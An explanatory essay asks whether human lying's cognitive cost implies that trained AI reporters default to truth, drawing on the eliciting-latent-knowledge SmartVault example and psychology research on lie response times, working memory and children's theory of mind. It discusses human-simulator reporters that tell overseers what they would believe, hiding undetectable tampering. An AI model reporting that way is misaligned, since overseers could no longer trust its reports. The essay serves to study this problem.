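# The Cognitive Load of Lying as an Analogy for Truthful AI Reporting

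## The argument from human lying to honest machines

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Psychologists explain the delay by cognitive load, the demand that a task places on limited mental resources such as attention and working memory (the small store that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it). A liar has more to do than a truth-teller, including keeping track of what the listener believes. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) hope that something similar is true of machines. They think that a system should need less computation to report what it has worked out than to work out what an overseer (the human or system that judges its answers during training) would believe, so training should tend to produce honest reports without much help.

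Suppose a buyer asks the seller of a used car whether the car has ever been in a crash. Another driver once ran into the back of it, and a garage repaired it well. The seller could be any of three people. Anna remembers the crash and says yes. Boris also remembers it but says no, and before answering he has to consider whether the buyer has noticed that the paint on the rear bumper is newer than the rest. Clara is selling the car for a relative and has never looked into its history. She looks at what the buyer can see, a clean car with straight panels and tidy papers, judges that anyone would assume it had never crashed, and says no.

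If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to believe, only Boris lies. Clara has no belief about the crash for her answer to contradict, though she misinforms the buyer just as much as he does. To answer, Anna needs her memory of the crash. Boris needs that memory, has to hold it back, and also needs a listener model, meaning a representation of what the buyer knows, believes and would find plausible. Clara needs only the listener model. If the bumper had still been dented, she would have said yes, because the buyer would have seen the dent.

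### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a machine that might answer as Clara does. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them instead. The AI searches many possible sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

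The core of the system is a predictor, which takes in the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show afterwards. People judge the predicted video because the actions are often too complicated to follow. But some sequences of actions lead to a video of a safe diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. A predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a theft must somehow represent the tampering, or it would have forecast an empty pedestal. When researchers say that such a system "knows" about the tampering, they mean roughly that the information is in the computation and the system's predictions depend on it.

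An obvious remedy is to ask the system questions, so Christiano and his co-authors imagine adding a reporter, a part that answers questions about what the predictor has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter shares the computation the predictor uses to infer the situation and has its own output for answers. It still has to learn to answer, which requires some basic machine learning.

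A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a language model it produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. In a procedure called gradient descent, it then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. Developers choose the data and the loss, and gradient descent finds weights that do well on them, but nobody writes down how the finished network arrives at its answers.

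In the SmartVault example, developers cannot train the reporter on the questions they care about most, because human judges would often label them wrongly. They can train it on easier cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, its actions are simple enough to follow, and any tampering is obvious. They then hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator answers by putting the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator answers by working out what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence. To make the difference exact, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams in which each node stands for a fact and arrows show which facts depend on which. The human's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with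 values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, giving what is there. A direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human's node to match. A human simulator takes only the video and the sequence of actions, and infers from them what a person would believe about the diamond's location.

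The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training cases. The judges understand those cases fully, so what they would believe is also what happened, just as Anna and Clara would both have said yes to a buyer who could see a dent. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and nothing in the data pushes gradient descent towards one over the other. Their answers differ only when a more capable AI finds a form of tampering that a person could not detect from the video, which the direct translator reports and the human simulator does not.

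Mistakes by the judges make the problem worse. Scott Alexander (2022), in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, gives the example of asking a language model what happens if you break a mirror. If the model answers that you get seven years of bad luck, a trainer can mark that answer wrong and a factual one right, and do the same for many other questions. But if the trainer gets one label wrong, the labels no longer all fit the rule "tell the truth", though they still fit the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true".

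Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. For a question about some variable Y, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible value y′, with the probabilities taken from the system's own model of the world. A system can therefore be honest and wrong. With enough capability and information its best guesses become correct, and honest answers are then also truthful ones. The counterpart of the human simulator is what they call an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge most likely, whether or not the evaluator is human.

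They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to anticipate, every system that performs optimally, under any change in its circumstances, is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. In their example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the system may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, which will be wrong on code whose faults the engineer cannot find.

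The second result covers only training strategies that do not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. A strategy that favoured honest systems would fall outside the proof. The result shows that the bad reporter is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

### Four premises

A difference in cost could supply the lean, and this is where the human liar comes in. Set out in full, the argument runs:

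1. Lying costs people more than telling the truth.
2. Much of that cost comes from modelling the listener.
3. A reporter that tells overseers what they would believe must do the same extra work.
4. Training favours the cheaper computation.

Therefore truthful reporting is the default.

The claim that lying takes people extra mental effort has the most direct evidence, since experimenters can time answers, and false ones are slower on average. The source of the extra effort is less clear. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, list several possible sources. A liar has to recall the truth and hold it back, watch their own behaviour to seem honest, and check whether the other person appears convinced. Lying may also take more deliberation.

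The argument works only if modelling the listener accounts for a good share of the extra effort of lying. A human simulator resembles Clara, who has no true answer to suppress. If people are slow to lie mainly because they must hold back the truth, as Boris must, then their slowness gives no reason to expect a human simulator to need a lot of computation.

Even if modelling her listener took Clara a lot of effort, that would not settle the comparison, because she is also spared the effort of finding out whether the car crashed. Morales and his co-authors make a similar point with a speaker who says things without regard for whether they are true, whom they call a "bullshitter", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Such a speaker need not represent the truth at all, so before running their experiment they predicted that a language model playing this part would do less reasoning than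 one playing a truth-teller. Clara differs from this speaker because she takes trouble over her listener, but the prediction illustrates how ignoring the truth can save effort.

This saving mostly disappears in the SmartVault, because the predictor has to work out where the diamond is to forecast the video, whichever reporter is attached to it. A human simulator leaves that result unused and does further work of its own. This makes the third premise more plausible for the vault than for a person in Clara's position, though how much work honest reporting takes compared with human simulation depends on how hard the predictor's knowledge is to translate.

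The last premise requires training to prefer methods that use little computation. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and an ordinary loss does not penalize computation, so either this preference is already present in the way networks learn (an inductive bias) or developers have to add it. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty for the reporter's computing time to the loss. Their intuition is that a direct translator can "look up" an answer, while a human simulator must reason through a whole human view of the situation. They count this among their more hopeful ideas but do not think it works in every case.

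### Who holds the intuition

The four premises reconstruct an argument that joins a finding about people to a hope about machines, and the hope is much more common than the full argument. Christiano and colleagues share some of it. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor must develop an understanding anyway and putting it into words may be the most natural way to answer. They also describe what optimists about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, seem to believe but don't quite say. Some expect honest answers to be easy to get, either because training on questions with known answers will carry over to harder ones or because some other practical method will turn up. Others expect trouble only with superhuman systems and hope that weaker ones, trained on tasks that people can break down and follow,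 will help solve the problem before then.

Optimism about generalization is the expectation that honesty will carry over from easy questions to hard ones. It is a view about what networks tend to learn and does not depend on any view about how people lie. Christiano takes it seriously but does not rely on it, partly because a network that already predicts people for its main task could reuse that ability to tell them what they expect.

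Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, reports a stronger version of the argument from conversations. Some people had proposed to her that honesty is an especially natural or simple strategy, so training would tend to select it, perhaps even if a system that played to its evaluators scored somewhat higher. It seemed to her a brittle bet that training would be powerful enough to produce a transformative AI yet too weak to move it away from honesty where honesty reliably scored lower. Her objection is strongest where the judges make mistakes. Where honest and dishonest strategies score the same, she still expects dishonest ones to be more likely, but she leaves the defence of that claim for elsewhere.

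Alexander gives the most accessible version of the intuition. He says the security system has already done the hard part by finding the diamond, so a translator only has to turn a few of its terms into human language, while a simulator has to reproduce an entire human train of thought. He is describing a penalty on complexity, meaning how much it takes to specify a method. This differs from running time, the number of steps the method takes, because a short program can run for a very long time. *Deception I ain't got time for that* focuses on running time. It treats computation as a limited resource and argues that a "speed prior", a preference for programs that finish in fewer steps, would disfavour deceptive ones.

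These arguments are all about computation. The case for looking things up in the vault would be just as strong if people lied as easily as they told the truth. The human evidence could add an example of a kind of mind in which deception is known to take more effort than honesty. Any appeal to psychology here is implicit, in the choice of words like "honest" and "natural".

Morales and colleagues explicitly draw on human lying, proposing that cognitive load in human liars has a direct counterpart in the number of reasoning tokens a language model generates. Reasoning tokens are the text that some models generate as intermediate working before the final answer, and generating more of them takes more forward passes. Morales and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of reasoning tokens appeared to rise with the time people needed for the same problems. They aim to detect untruthful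 answers by counting tokens, which can be possible even when a company keeps the reasoning itself hidden. They do not claim that the extra computation would lead training to produce honest models. The explicit appeal to human lying also comes up in informal debate about AI honesty, where the usual reply is that networks and people come about in such different ways that human difficulty with lying is weak evidence about machines.

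The analogy also depends on whether a human simulator lies at all. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model knows it is false. To test for that knowledge, they ask the same question in a neutral setting and under pressure, then check whether the answers conflict. A human simulator could give the same false answer both times, because a human overseer would hold the same false belief both times. The predictor would contain the knowledge of the tampering, but the part of the system that answers questions would not use it. Evidence about how much effort lying takes, in people or in language models, applies to such a system only to the extent that Boris's work overlaps with Clara's.

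### Three meanings of "default"

Even if all four premises hold, "truthful reporting is the default" could mean three things. The first is that the true answer is the easiest to compute. A forward pass in an ordinary language model takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether the answer is true or false, so an easier answer has to differ in some other way, such as using less of the network's capacity, being ready after fewer layers, or needing fewer reasoning tokens.

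The default can also mean the answer given when there is little time, which is often roughly what psychologists have in mind. In Discover's *Lying takes more brainpower than telling the truth*, Xiaoqing Hu, then a doctoral candidate in psychology at Northwestern University, says that "Honesty is our default mode", and explains that a liar has to inhibit the honest response and activate a dishonest one. The corresponding test for a language model is to make it answer at once. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) did this with moral dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. According to a summary from Harvard, a model either answered immediately or first deliberated for a fixed number of sentences. Deliberation made the models more likely to choose honesty, whereas earlier studies had found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to think. So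 a quick answer is not necessarily the honest one.

For AI safety, the important default is the answer that training selects, which may be neither the quickest nor the one that takes the least computation. For a network learning multiplication, rounding 17 × 24 to 400 may well take less computation than getting 408, but 400 adds to the loss, so training will push the network towards 408 if it has the capacity to get there. Differences in computation can decide the outcome only where the loss does not. As long as the judges make no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so a small difference in computation might matter a lot. Once the labels contain errors that a network can learn to predict, the human simulator has the lower loss, and the direct translator would have to need less computation, and training would have to favour that strongly enough to make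 up for its higher loss.

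## The mental steps in a lie and the time they take

The extra response time for a lie is how much longer a person takes to answer falsely than to answer the same kind of question truthfully. It covers several mental steps. A human simulator has counterparts to only some of these steps, so it matters which ones take the extra time.

### What a liar has to do

The most detailed account of these steps is the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory (ADCAT). *A social-cognitive framework for understanding serious lies* (Walczyk, Harris and colleagues, 2014) proposed it for high-stakes lies that people tell when asked for the truth. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps of its predecessor, which Boris can illustrate.

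The buyer's question brings the truth from Boris's long-term memory into his working memory, usually without his trying. He considers the truth and the situation and decides to lie, as people mostly do when they expect to gain by it. He then has to hold back the true answer, which is harder the more often he has given it before. Next he constructs a lie, which has to be coherent and plausible to a buyer who may have noticed the fresh paint. Liars often alter the truth only slightly, because this takes less effort and sounds more believable, so Boris might add that someone scraped the bumper in a car park. Finally, he tells the lie.

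A liar may also have to keep up the lie over time. If the buyer comes back a week later with a mechanic, Boris must tell the same story again. Walczyk and colleagues argue in their 2013 review that the steps then change. Instead of deciding to lie and constructing a story, he remembers to lie, recalls the story and adjusts it to the people present. This takes less effort than lying on the spot, but people still make mistakes. *The effect of lying on memory in daily life* reports interviews that followed a mock shopping trip. The truth-tellers gave one wrong answer, and two groups of liars gave 15 and 16. A typical mistake for a liar was to answer no when asked about an item that the shop had not stocked, which looks like a failure to keep to the story.

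Sporer (2016), in *Deception and Cognitive Load*, starts from memory and pays as much attention to truth-tellers as to liars. He uses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, in which a "central executive" directs attention, separate stores briefly hold sounds and images, and a buffer links them to long-term memory. In Sporer's view, true and false stories both draw on long-term memory. People who lived through an event have specific memories of it and many cues that lead to them, while people who did not have to rely on general knowledge of how such events go or borrow from similar experiences. In one of his studies, many people told to invent an account of their driving exam later admitted using memories of their own driving lessons.

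Both models predict that lies take longer, but for partly different reasons. In ADCAT, the delay comes from extra work that only liars do, and a large part of that work is holding back the truth. Sporer accepts that liars do extra work but thinks some of the gap exists because truth-tellers can quickly retrieve what happened. He also wants his model to cover lies with no truth to suppress, such as an invented achievement in a job interview.

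He has some evidence for the head start. His group asked people about a driving exam that some had taken and others were about to take. Those who had not yet taken it were the liars, so they had no memory of the exam to suppress. They still took considerably longer to answer three of the four open questions, even though everyone had been free to prepare and did so for a little over two minutes on average. The samples were small. Clara has no memory to draw on either, but she does not have to make up details.

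### Timing the steps with coloured squares

Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, tried to separate the steps with a simple task. A student saw the word LIE or TRUTH on a screen, pressed a key to confirm it, and then saw a coloured square. The student named either its colour or a different one, and a microphone registered when the answer began. Between 19 and 36 students contributed data to each of five experiments.

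The first two experiments were about the decision to lie. The squares were red or blue, and on some trials the student saw the word CHOICE and decided whether to lie. In the second experiment the screen also reminded students of their choice, because some seemed to have lost track of it in the first. The third and fourth experiments varied the number of colours, and so the number of possible lies. In the fifth there were three colours, but students could not use one of them as a lie. If red was off limits, a student had two possible lies for a red square but only one, blue, for a green square.

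| Experiment | Condition | Truth (ms) | Lie (ms) | Gap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructed | 759 | 823 | 64 |
| 1 | Own choice | 854 | 857 | 3 |
| 2 | Instructed | 669 | 763 | 94 |
| 2 | Own choice | 708 | 770 | 62 |
| 3 | One possible lie | 813 | 866 | 53 |
| 3 | Two possible lies | 808 | 937 | 129 |
| 4 | Two possible lies | 729 | 875 | 146 |
| 4 | Three possible lies | 726 | 888 | 162 |
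| 5 | Two possible lies | 763 | 910 | 147 |
| 5 | One lie left by the ban | 775 | 860 | 86 |

When there were only two colours and students were told to lie, they didn't have to decide whether to lie or which lie to tell. Lies still took 53 to 94 milliseconds (ms) longer than true answers. Williams and colleagues conclude that this extra time comes from suppressing the truth, though they leave open how suppression works. The true colour may come to mind first, so that a liar has to reject it and then retrieve a second answer. Or suppression may weaken the true answer in long-term memory, which makes the possible answers closer in strength and harder to choose between.

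A student who says "blue" for red and "red" for blue may simply be applying a reversed rule, and switching between rules also takes time. Vartanian, Kwantes and colleagues (2013) considered this objection to their own experiment in *Right inferior frontal gyrus activation as a neural marker of successful lying*. They replied that such a switch usually adds about 100 ms, while their participants took over 300 ms longer to lie. That reply doesn't rule out rule-switching for the two-colour squares, where the whole gap is under 100 ms.

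The time spent choosing a lie is easier to see. Adding a third colour slowed lies by 71 ms and did not change the time truths took. A fourth colour slowed lies by only another 13 ms, which is within the noise. Having to choose therefore seems to add a single delay, and people do not seem to examine the possible lies one by one. If the times for the steps simply add up, about 53 of the 129 ms in the three-colour task go to steps that a liar takes even when only one lie is available, and the other 76 ms go to choosing.

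In the fifth experiment, banning a colour made lying 49 ms faster when it reduced two possible lies to one. Students apparently dropped the forbidden colour before they began to choose, since otherwise they would have had one more answer to hold back. Williams and colleagues intended the ban as a simple version of the plausibility check. It is very simple, because the students only had to follow a fixed rule and didn't have to convince anyone, whereas Boris has to work out what this particular buyer would believe.

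Deciding to lie added little time to the lie. In the second experiment, choosing slowed truths by 39 ms and lies by only 7 ms. Williams and colleagues suggest that anyone who chooses has both answers in mind, so even a truth-teller has to push one aside. But the clock started when the square appeared, after the student had chosen, so the experiments measured the decision's effect on the response that followed, not how long the decision took. The decision could be slow for a serious lie, as it is in ADCAT. According to *An empirical test of the decision to lie component* (2016), people in ADCAT decide as if they were using a mathematical formula.

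Clara has no truth to suppress, so she would avoid most of the delays in the table. She also doesn't have to choose among equally good lies, because she wants the one answer that the buyer would expect. Her effort goes into finding out what that answer is, a step that the task with coloured squares doesn't include.

### How large the difference is

Small experiments with students could give a chance result, so many studies together give a better estimate of the gap. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants. It included only computer tasks in which each participant lied at least 20 times and told the truth at least 20 times. In the 90 studies that reported mean response times, lies took an average of 115 ms longer than truthful answers.

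To compare different tasks, they used a standardised effect, d, which divides the mean difference by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their mean). Suppose that a group takes 1,000 ms on average to answer truthfully and 1,115 ms to lie, and that the extra time varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 110 ms. Then

d = (1,115 − 1,000) / 110 ≈ 1.05.

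If the extra times follow a bell curve, about 85 people in 100 are slower when they lie.

Papers often give the spread of the response times but not the spread of the extra time. It can be worked out with

SD of the extra time = √(SD_lie² + SD_truth² − 2 × r × SD_lie × SD_truth),

where r is the correlation between people's times for lies and for truths. It is high, because people who are slow at one are usually slow at the other. Where a study did not report it, Suchotzki and colleagues used 0.88 for most tasks.

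*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis that has only Verschuere as an author in common with this one, reports average times of 1,019 ms for truths and 1,205 ms for lies, with standard deviations of 210 and 270 ms. If truth and lie times have a correlation of r = 0.88, the standard deviation of the extra time is about 131 ms, and d is 186 / 131, or 1.42. The paper's own figure, from combining the individual studies, is 1.45. If one group had lied and another had told the truth, the 186 ms would have been divided by the ordinary spread of response times, about 242 ms, giving a d of only 0.77. The large values in this research mean that a person's lies are reliably slower than the same person's truths, not that a stranger's slow answer is probably a lie.

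The raw average of the 114 studies was d = 1.26. The often-quoted figure of 1.05 is corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and of researchers to leave weak ones unpublished. Suchotzki and colleagues plotted each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, but small studies with small effects were scarce. The researchers then used a standard method to add 23 imaginary studies and restore the symmetry, which lowered the average to 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.17). Studies that recorded response times only as a side measure support this estimate. Their uncorrected average was 1.06, and a weak response-time result would probably not have prevented their publication.

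The studies used four kinds of task. In the Concealed Information Test, people deny recognising a series of items, such as first names, one of which is their own. In the Sheffield Lie Test, people answer the same questions both truthfully and falsely, depending on a cue such as the colour of the text. In the Differentiation of Deception task, they lie in response to one set of questions and answer another set truthfully. The autobiographical Implicit Association Test is less direct. People sort statements using two keys, and they "lie" by sorting a true event from their own life with the same key as false statements.

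| Task | Mean gap (ms) | d before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed Information Test | 49 | 1.30 |
| Sheffield Lie Test | 180 | 1.29 |
| Differentiation of Deception | 106 | 1.35 |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | 149 | 0.82 |

The last task has a reliably smaller d than the other three, and its millisecond figure comes from only three studies. The Concealed Information Test and the Sheffield Lie Test have almost the same d, although the gap in milliseconds is nearly four times as large in one as in the other. We can therefore infer from a d near 1 how consistent the delay is, but very little about how much mental work it represents.

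Some of the delay may not come from lying. People's own names catch their attention, and in the Concealed Information Test the effect was about twice as large for important items as for trivial ones (1.60 against 0.74). Suchotzki and colleagues add that lying may be more emotional than telling the truth, and emotion can slow people down. They also excluded one study with a very large effect in the opposite direction (d = −6.9). People in that study had to answer "yes" to tell the truth, which was the right response only about one time in ten, so the truthful answers were slow because they were rare.

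Apart from that case, no study in the main analysis found truths reliably slower than lies. This strongly supports the first premise, that lying takes people more mental effort, but only under certain conditions. Two older meta-analyses of interviews found effects of 0.02 and 0.13. The researchers in those studies timed only a few answers, often with stopwatches, and did not ask people to hurry. Suchotzki and colleagues blame these conditions for the weak results, and they may be right, but they also say that their own finding may not carry over to conversation. Someone who has a moment to think before answering can do much of the mental work of lying in that time.

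People can also hide the extra time that lying takes. In 17 further studies, participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers. The average effect was d = 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.82 in the ordinary conditions that some of these studies also included. These results don't show that lying had become easier, because a person who delays every true answer by a fifth of a second can remove the time difference while still doing all the mental work of lying.

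Even without such coaching, the effect was smaller when experimenters urged people to lie convincingly (1.00, against 1.33 in studies that reported no encouragement). People may have thought of the same trick themselves, or they may have concentrated harder and lied faster. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether the truths slowed down or the lies sped up.

### Does lying use up working memory?

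Lying seems to use working memory at several steps. Liars keep the truth in mind so they don't let it slip, and they also have to remember the lie and perhaps compare it with what the listener knows. If this is what makes lies slow, giving people something else to remember should slow their lies much more than their true answers. Aldert Vrij and other psychologists proposed giving suspects a second task during questioning to catch liars.

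Verschuere and colleagues tested the idea with 21 studies and 792 participants. Their results went the other way:

| | Truth (ms) | Lie (ms) | Gap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added load | 1,019 | 1,205 | 186 |
| Added load | 1,054 | 1,201 | 147 |

Load slowed truths by 35 ms and had almost no effect on the speed of lies. This narrowed the gap between them, and the change was small but statistically reliable (a standardised effect of −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.02). Of the 21 studies, eight found that load narrowed the gap, two found that load widened it, and eleven found no clear effect.

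The average combines quite varied results, because Verschuere and colleagues counted many things as load. Most studies gave people an additional task, but others used stress, a deadline, a night without sleep, or questions in a foreign language. The narrowing was largest for foreign languages (−0.56, from three studies) and not reliable for additional tasks alone (−0.13, from twelve). The collection also includes three of the experiments with coloured squares. The one that added a third colour is among the two studies in which load widened the gap, but it gave people more lies to choose from, which is hard to see as a general burden on working memory. The experiment with the banned colour is among the eight that narrowed the gap.

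The narrowing appeared mainly in unpublished studies (−0.34), while published ones averaged almost zero (−0.02). Verschuere and colleagues suspect that researchers or journals held back results that contradicted the prevailing view. It is fairly safe to conclude that added load does not generally widen the gap, but less certain that it narrows it.

Experiments that load memory directly produce similar results. Vartanian and colleagues had 15 people memorise four or six digits and then say, truthfully or not, whether a test digit had been among them. With four digits, truthful answers took 1,203 ms and lies took 1,555 ms. With six, truthful answers took 1,332 ms and lies took 1,719 ms. The gap grew from 352 to 387 ms, but with so few people, the 35 ms increase could not be distinguished from chance. If lying and remembering had competed for the same limited mental resource, doing both should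 have added clearly more time than the sum of what each adds separately.

The brain scans from this experiment did show an interaction. Holding six digits in memory instead of four raised activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that researchers associate with inhibition, when people lied but not when they told the truth. Vartanian and colleagues take this to mean that suppressing the truth needs more effort when working memory is busy. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from 15 people, and any extra effort did not reliably widen the gap in response time between lies and truths.

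*Lie construction affects information storage under high memory load condition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether constructing a lie interferes with storing information in memory. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 people who memorised four or six shapes and then answered honestly or deceptively whether a test shape had been among them. One component of the signal grows with the number of items a person is holding in memory. It was the same for lies and truths when people held four shapes, but weaker during lies when they held six, which suggests that constructing a lie left them with fewer shapes in memory.

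Liu and colleagues also estimated how many shapes people had stored from their answers, using the formula

K = S × (H − F),

where S is the number of shapes shown, H is the share of old shapes that people correctly recognised, and F is the share of new shapes that they wrongly took for old. With six shapes, K was 4.39 for truths and 4.10 for lies. With four it was 3.65 and 3.41. On this measure lying cost about a quarter of a shape under either load, which does not fit the electrical signal. Slips could explain the mismatch, since a liar who forgets to reverse an answer looks exactly like a person who has forgotten the shape. The brain signal is the better evidence that lying can take up storage space, and it suggests that this happens only when the space is nearly full.

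Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, told students to respond to general-knowledge statements either truthfully or with a lie while remembering the last word of each statement. The number of words to remember rose from two to five, and the researchers predicted that this load would hurt lying more than truth-telling. The comparison group received no real brain stimulation. With two or three words to remember, students in this group always told the truth when instructed to, but with four or five they did so only about 94% of the time. Their success at lying varied between 81% and 91% with no clear trend. The gap in response times between lies and truths did not reliably grow as the load increased.

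They also passed a weak current through the scalp over the inferior frontal cortex of other students. One form of stimulation on the right side, over roughly the region that Vartanian and colleagues had identified, lowered success at telling the truth from 100% to about 90% and left success at lying unchanged. The researchers chose this comparison after looking at the data, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so it needs repeating. Still, it is odd that disturbing a region thought to suppress the truth would make telling the truth harder.

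Findings on how people differ in lying are inconclusive. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* describes one study in which observers found people with a larger working memory more believable, and another in which lying slowed people with a larger working memory more than those with a smaller working memory.

Lies remained slower than truths with and without load, so the basic finding stands. But these results count against the simple version of the theory, in which telling the truth takes almost no mental effort and lying places heavy demands on working memory. If that version were right, load should have impaired lying more than truth-telling. Verschuere and colleagues compare the effect to a fast car that beats a slow one on an open road but takes just as long in a traffic jam. A truthful answer is normally quick because the truth comes to mind easily, and load removes some of that advantage.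 They call this explanation speculative, but it fits Sporer's view that part of the gap exists because the truth comes to mind sooner.

The delay may come mainly from conflict between the true answer and the false one, rather than from a lack of room in memory. Suchotzki and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered by moving a hand-held game controller towards one of two options. When they lied, their arms first drifted towards the true answer. This kind of conflict could slow every lie by a similar amount, whether or not the person is also remembering a row of digits.

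Either explanation affects how far the human evidence supports the case for honest AI. A human simulator, like Clara, would not face the conflict. A head start for the truth could carry over to machines, but only if the truth is ready to use, as a person's own name or the colour of a square is. A direct translator would have that head start only if the predictor stored its knowledge in a form that was easy to turn into an answer.

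## Whether modelling the listener causes the cost

Conflict with the truth and the truth's head start would slow a liar even if there were nobody to convince. The argument's second premise requires that modelling the listener also causes delay. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to represent what other people know, want and believe. A liar needs some of this ability because a lie is an attempt to give someone a false belief. *Gender difference in spontaneous deception* describes a common division of deception into three processes: reading the other person's mind, making decisions and controlling one's own behaviour.

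But an ability can be necessary for a task and still take very little time. A driver has to know what a red light means, yet recalling it hardly delays the braking. Evidence that liars use theory of mind therefore does not show how much of their delay comes from using it.

### Children who learn to lie

Children start to lie at around two or three, and those with a better theory of mind tend to lie more. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested whether better theory of mind causes more lying. According to *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, a child hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where the candy was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only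 by pointing to the empty cup.

The experiment continued with 42 children, aged about three, who had told the truth on all ten trials. The researchers randomly assigned them to theory-of-mind training or to control tasks about quantities, in six sessions on alternate days. In the training, a child might guess that a pencil box held pencils, discover that it held something else, and then say what a person who had not looked inside would expect to find. Afterwards, the trained children lied more in the hiding game than the control group, and the difference lasted more than a month.

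Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that theory of mind helps to produce lying, because it rules out the explanation that children who lie are simply ahead in everything. However, the researchers counted lies and did not time them. A child who has just grasped that a lie could work may tell one with little effort.

Learning to deceive may also improve theory of mind. In *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) describe a later experiment in which children who learned to deceive in the hiding game also improved at theory of mind. They consider it weaker evidence because the final test came only a day after four days of practice. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, four sessions of conversation about other people's minds made older children more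 likely to tell prosocial lies (lies for someone else's benefit), but the effect had faded six months later.

Outside training experiments, the link between theory of mind and lying is weak. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23, which means the two measures share about 5% of their variation. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites another meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.13 between children's lying and their executive functions, the abilities people use to direct their own thinking, such as holding back an impulse or switching between tasks. These results give no reason to think executive functions matter more to children's lying than theory of mind does, but both explain little of why some children lie more than others.

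Studies that follow children over time differ on which part of theory of mind predicts lying. Wang and colleagues tested 104 preschoolers three times at four-month intervals. Earlier understanding of false beliefs predicted more lying later, even after the researchers accounted for inhibitory control, but early lying did not predict later understanding of false beliefs. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 slightly younger children on a similar schedule. In their study, understanding that other people can want different things predicted lying (standardised coefficient 0.23), but understanding false beliefs did not. Inhibitory control fell just short of statistical significance as a predictor.

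At the first test in Zhao and colleagues' data, the children lied on an average of 4.55 of ten trials, but only 10% of them passed the false-belief task. No child could lie more than ten times, so at least 45% must have lied at least once, and more than a third must have lied without passing. This was possible because the researcher always trusted the child's answer, so a child could learn from losing a few stickers that pointing to the empty cup wins. Following that rule takes no more thought about a listener than naming the wrong colour of a square.

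### What brain scans add

Brain-imaging studies can show which regions work harder when adults lie than when they tell the truth. In 2009, Christ and colleagues combined such studies to find out what executive control contributes to lying. According to Sánchez and colleagues, 10 of the 13 prefrontal regions that the meta-analysis linked to deception are typically associated with working memory, inhibitory control or task switching. On this evidence, lying seems to depend mainly on executive control.

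Lisofsky and colleagues asked about social cognition instead. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* reports that their 2014 meta-analysis of 24 imaging studies connected deception to processes beyond the executive functions, including moral reasoning. But the meta-analysis also highlighted the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to conflict. Lisofsky and colleagues suggested that lying produces more conflict in social situations where people are especially supposed to be honest. A real listener could therefore make lying harder without giving the liar much more to work out.

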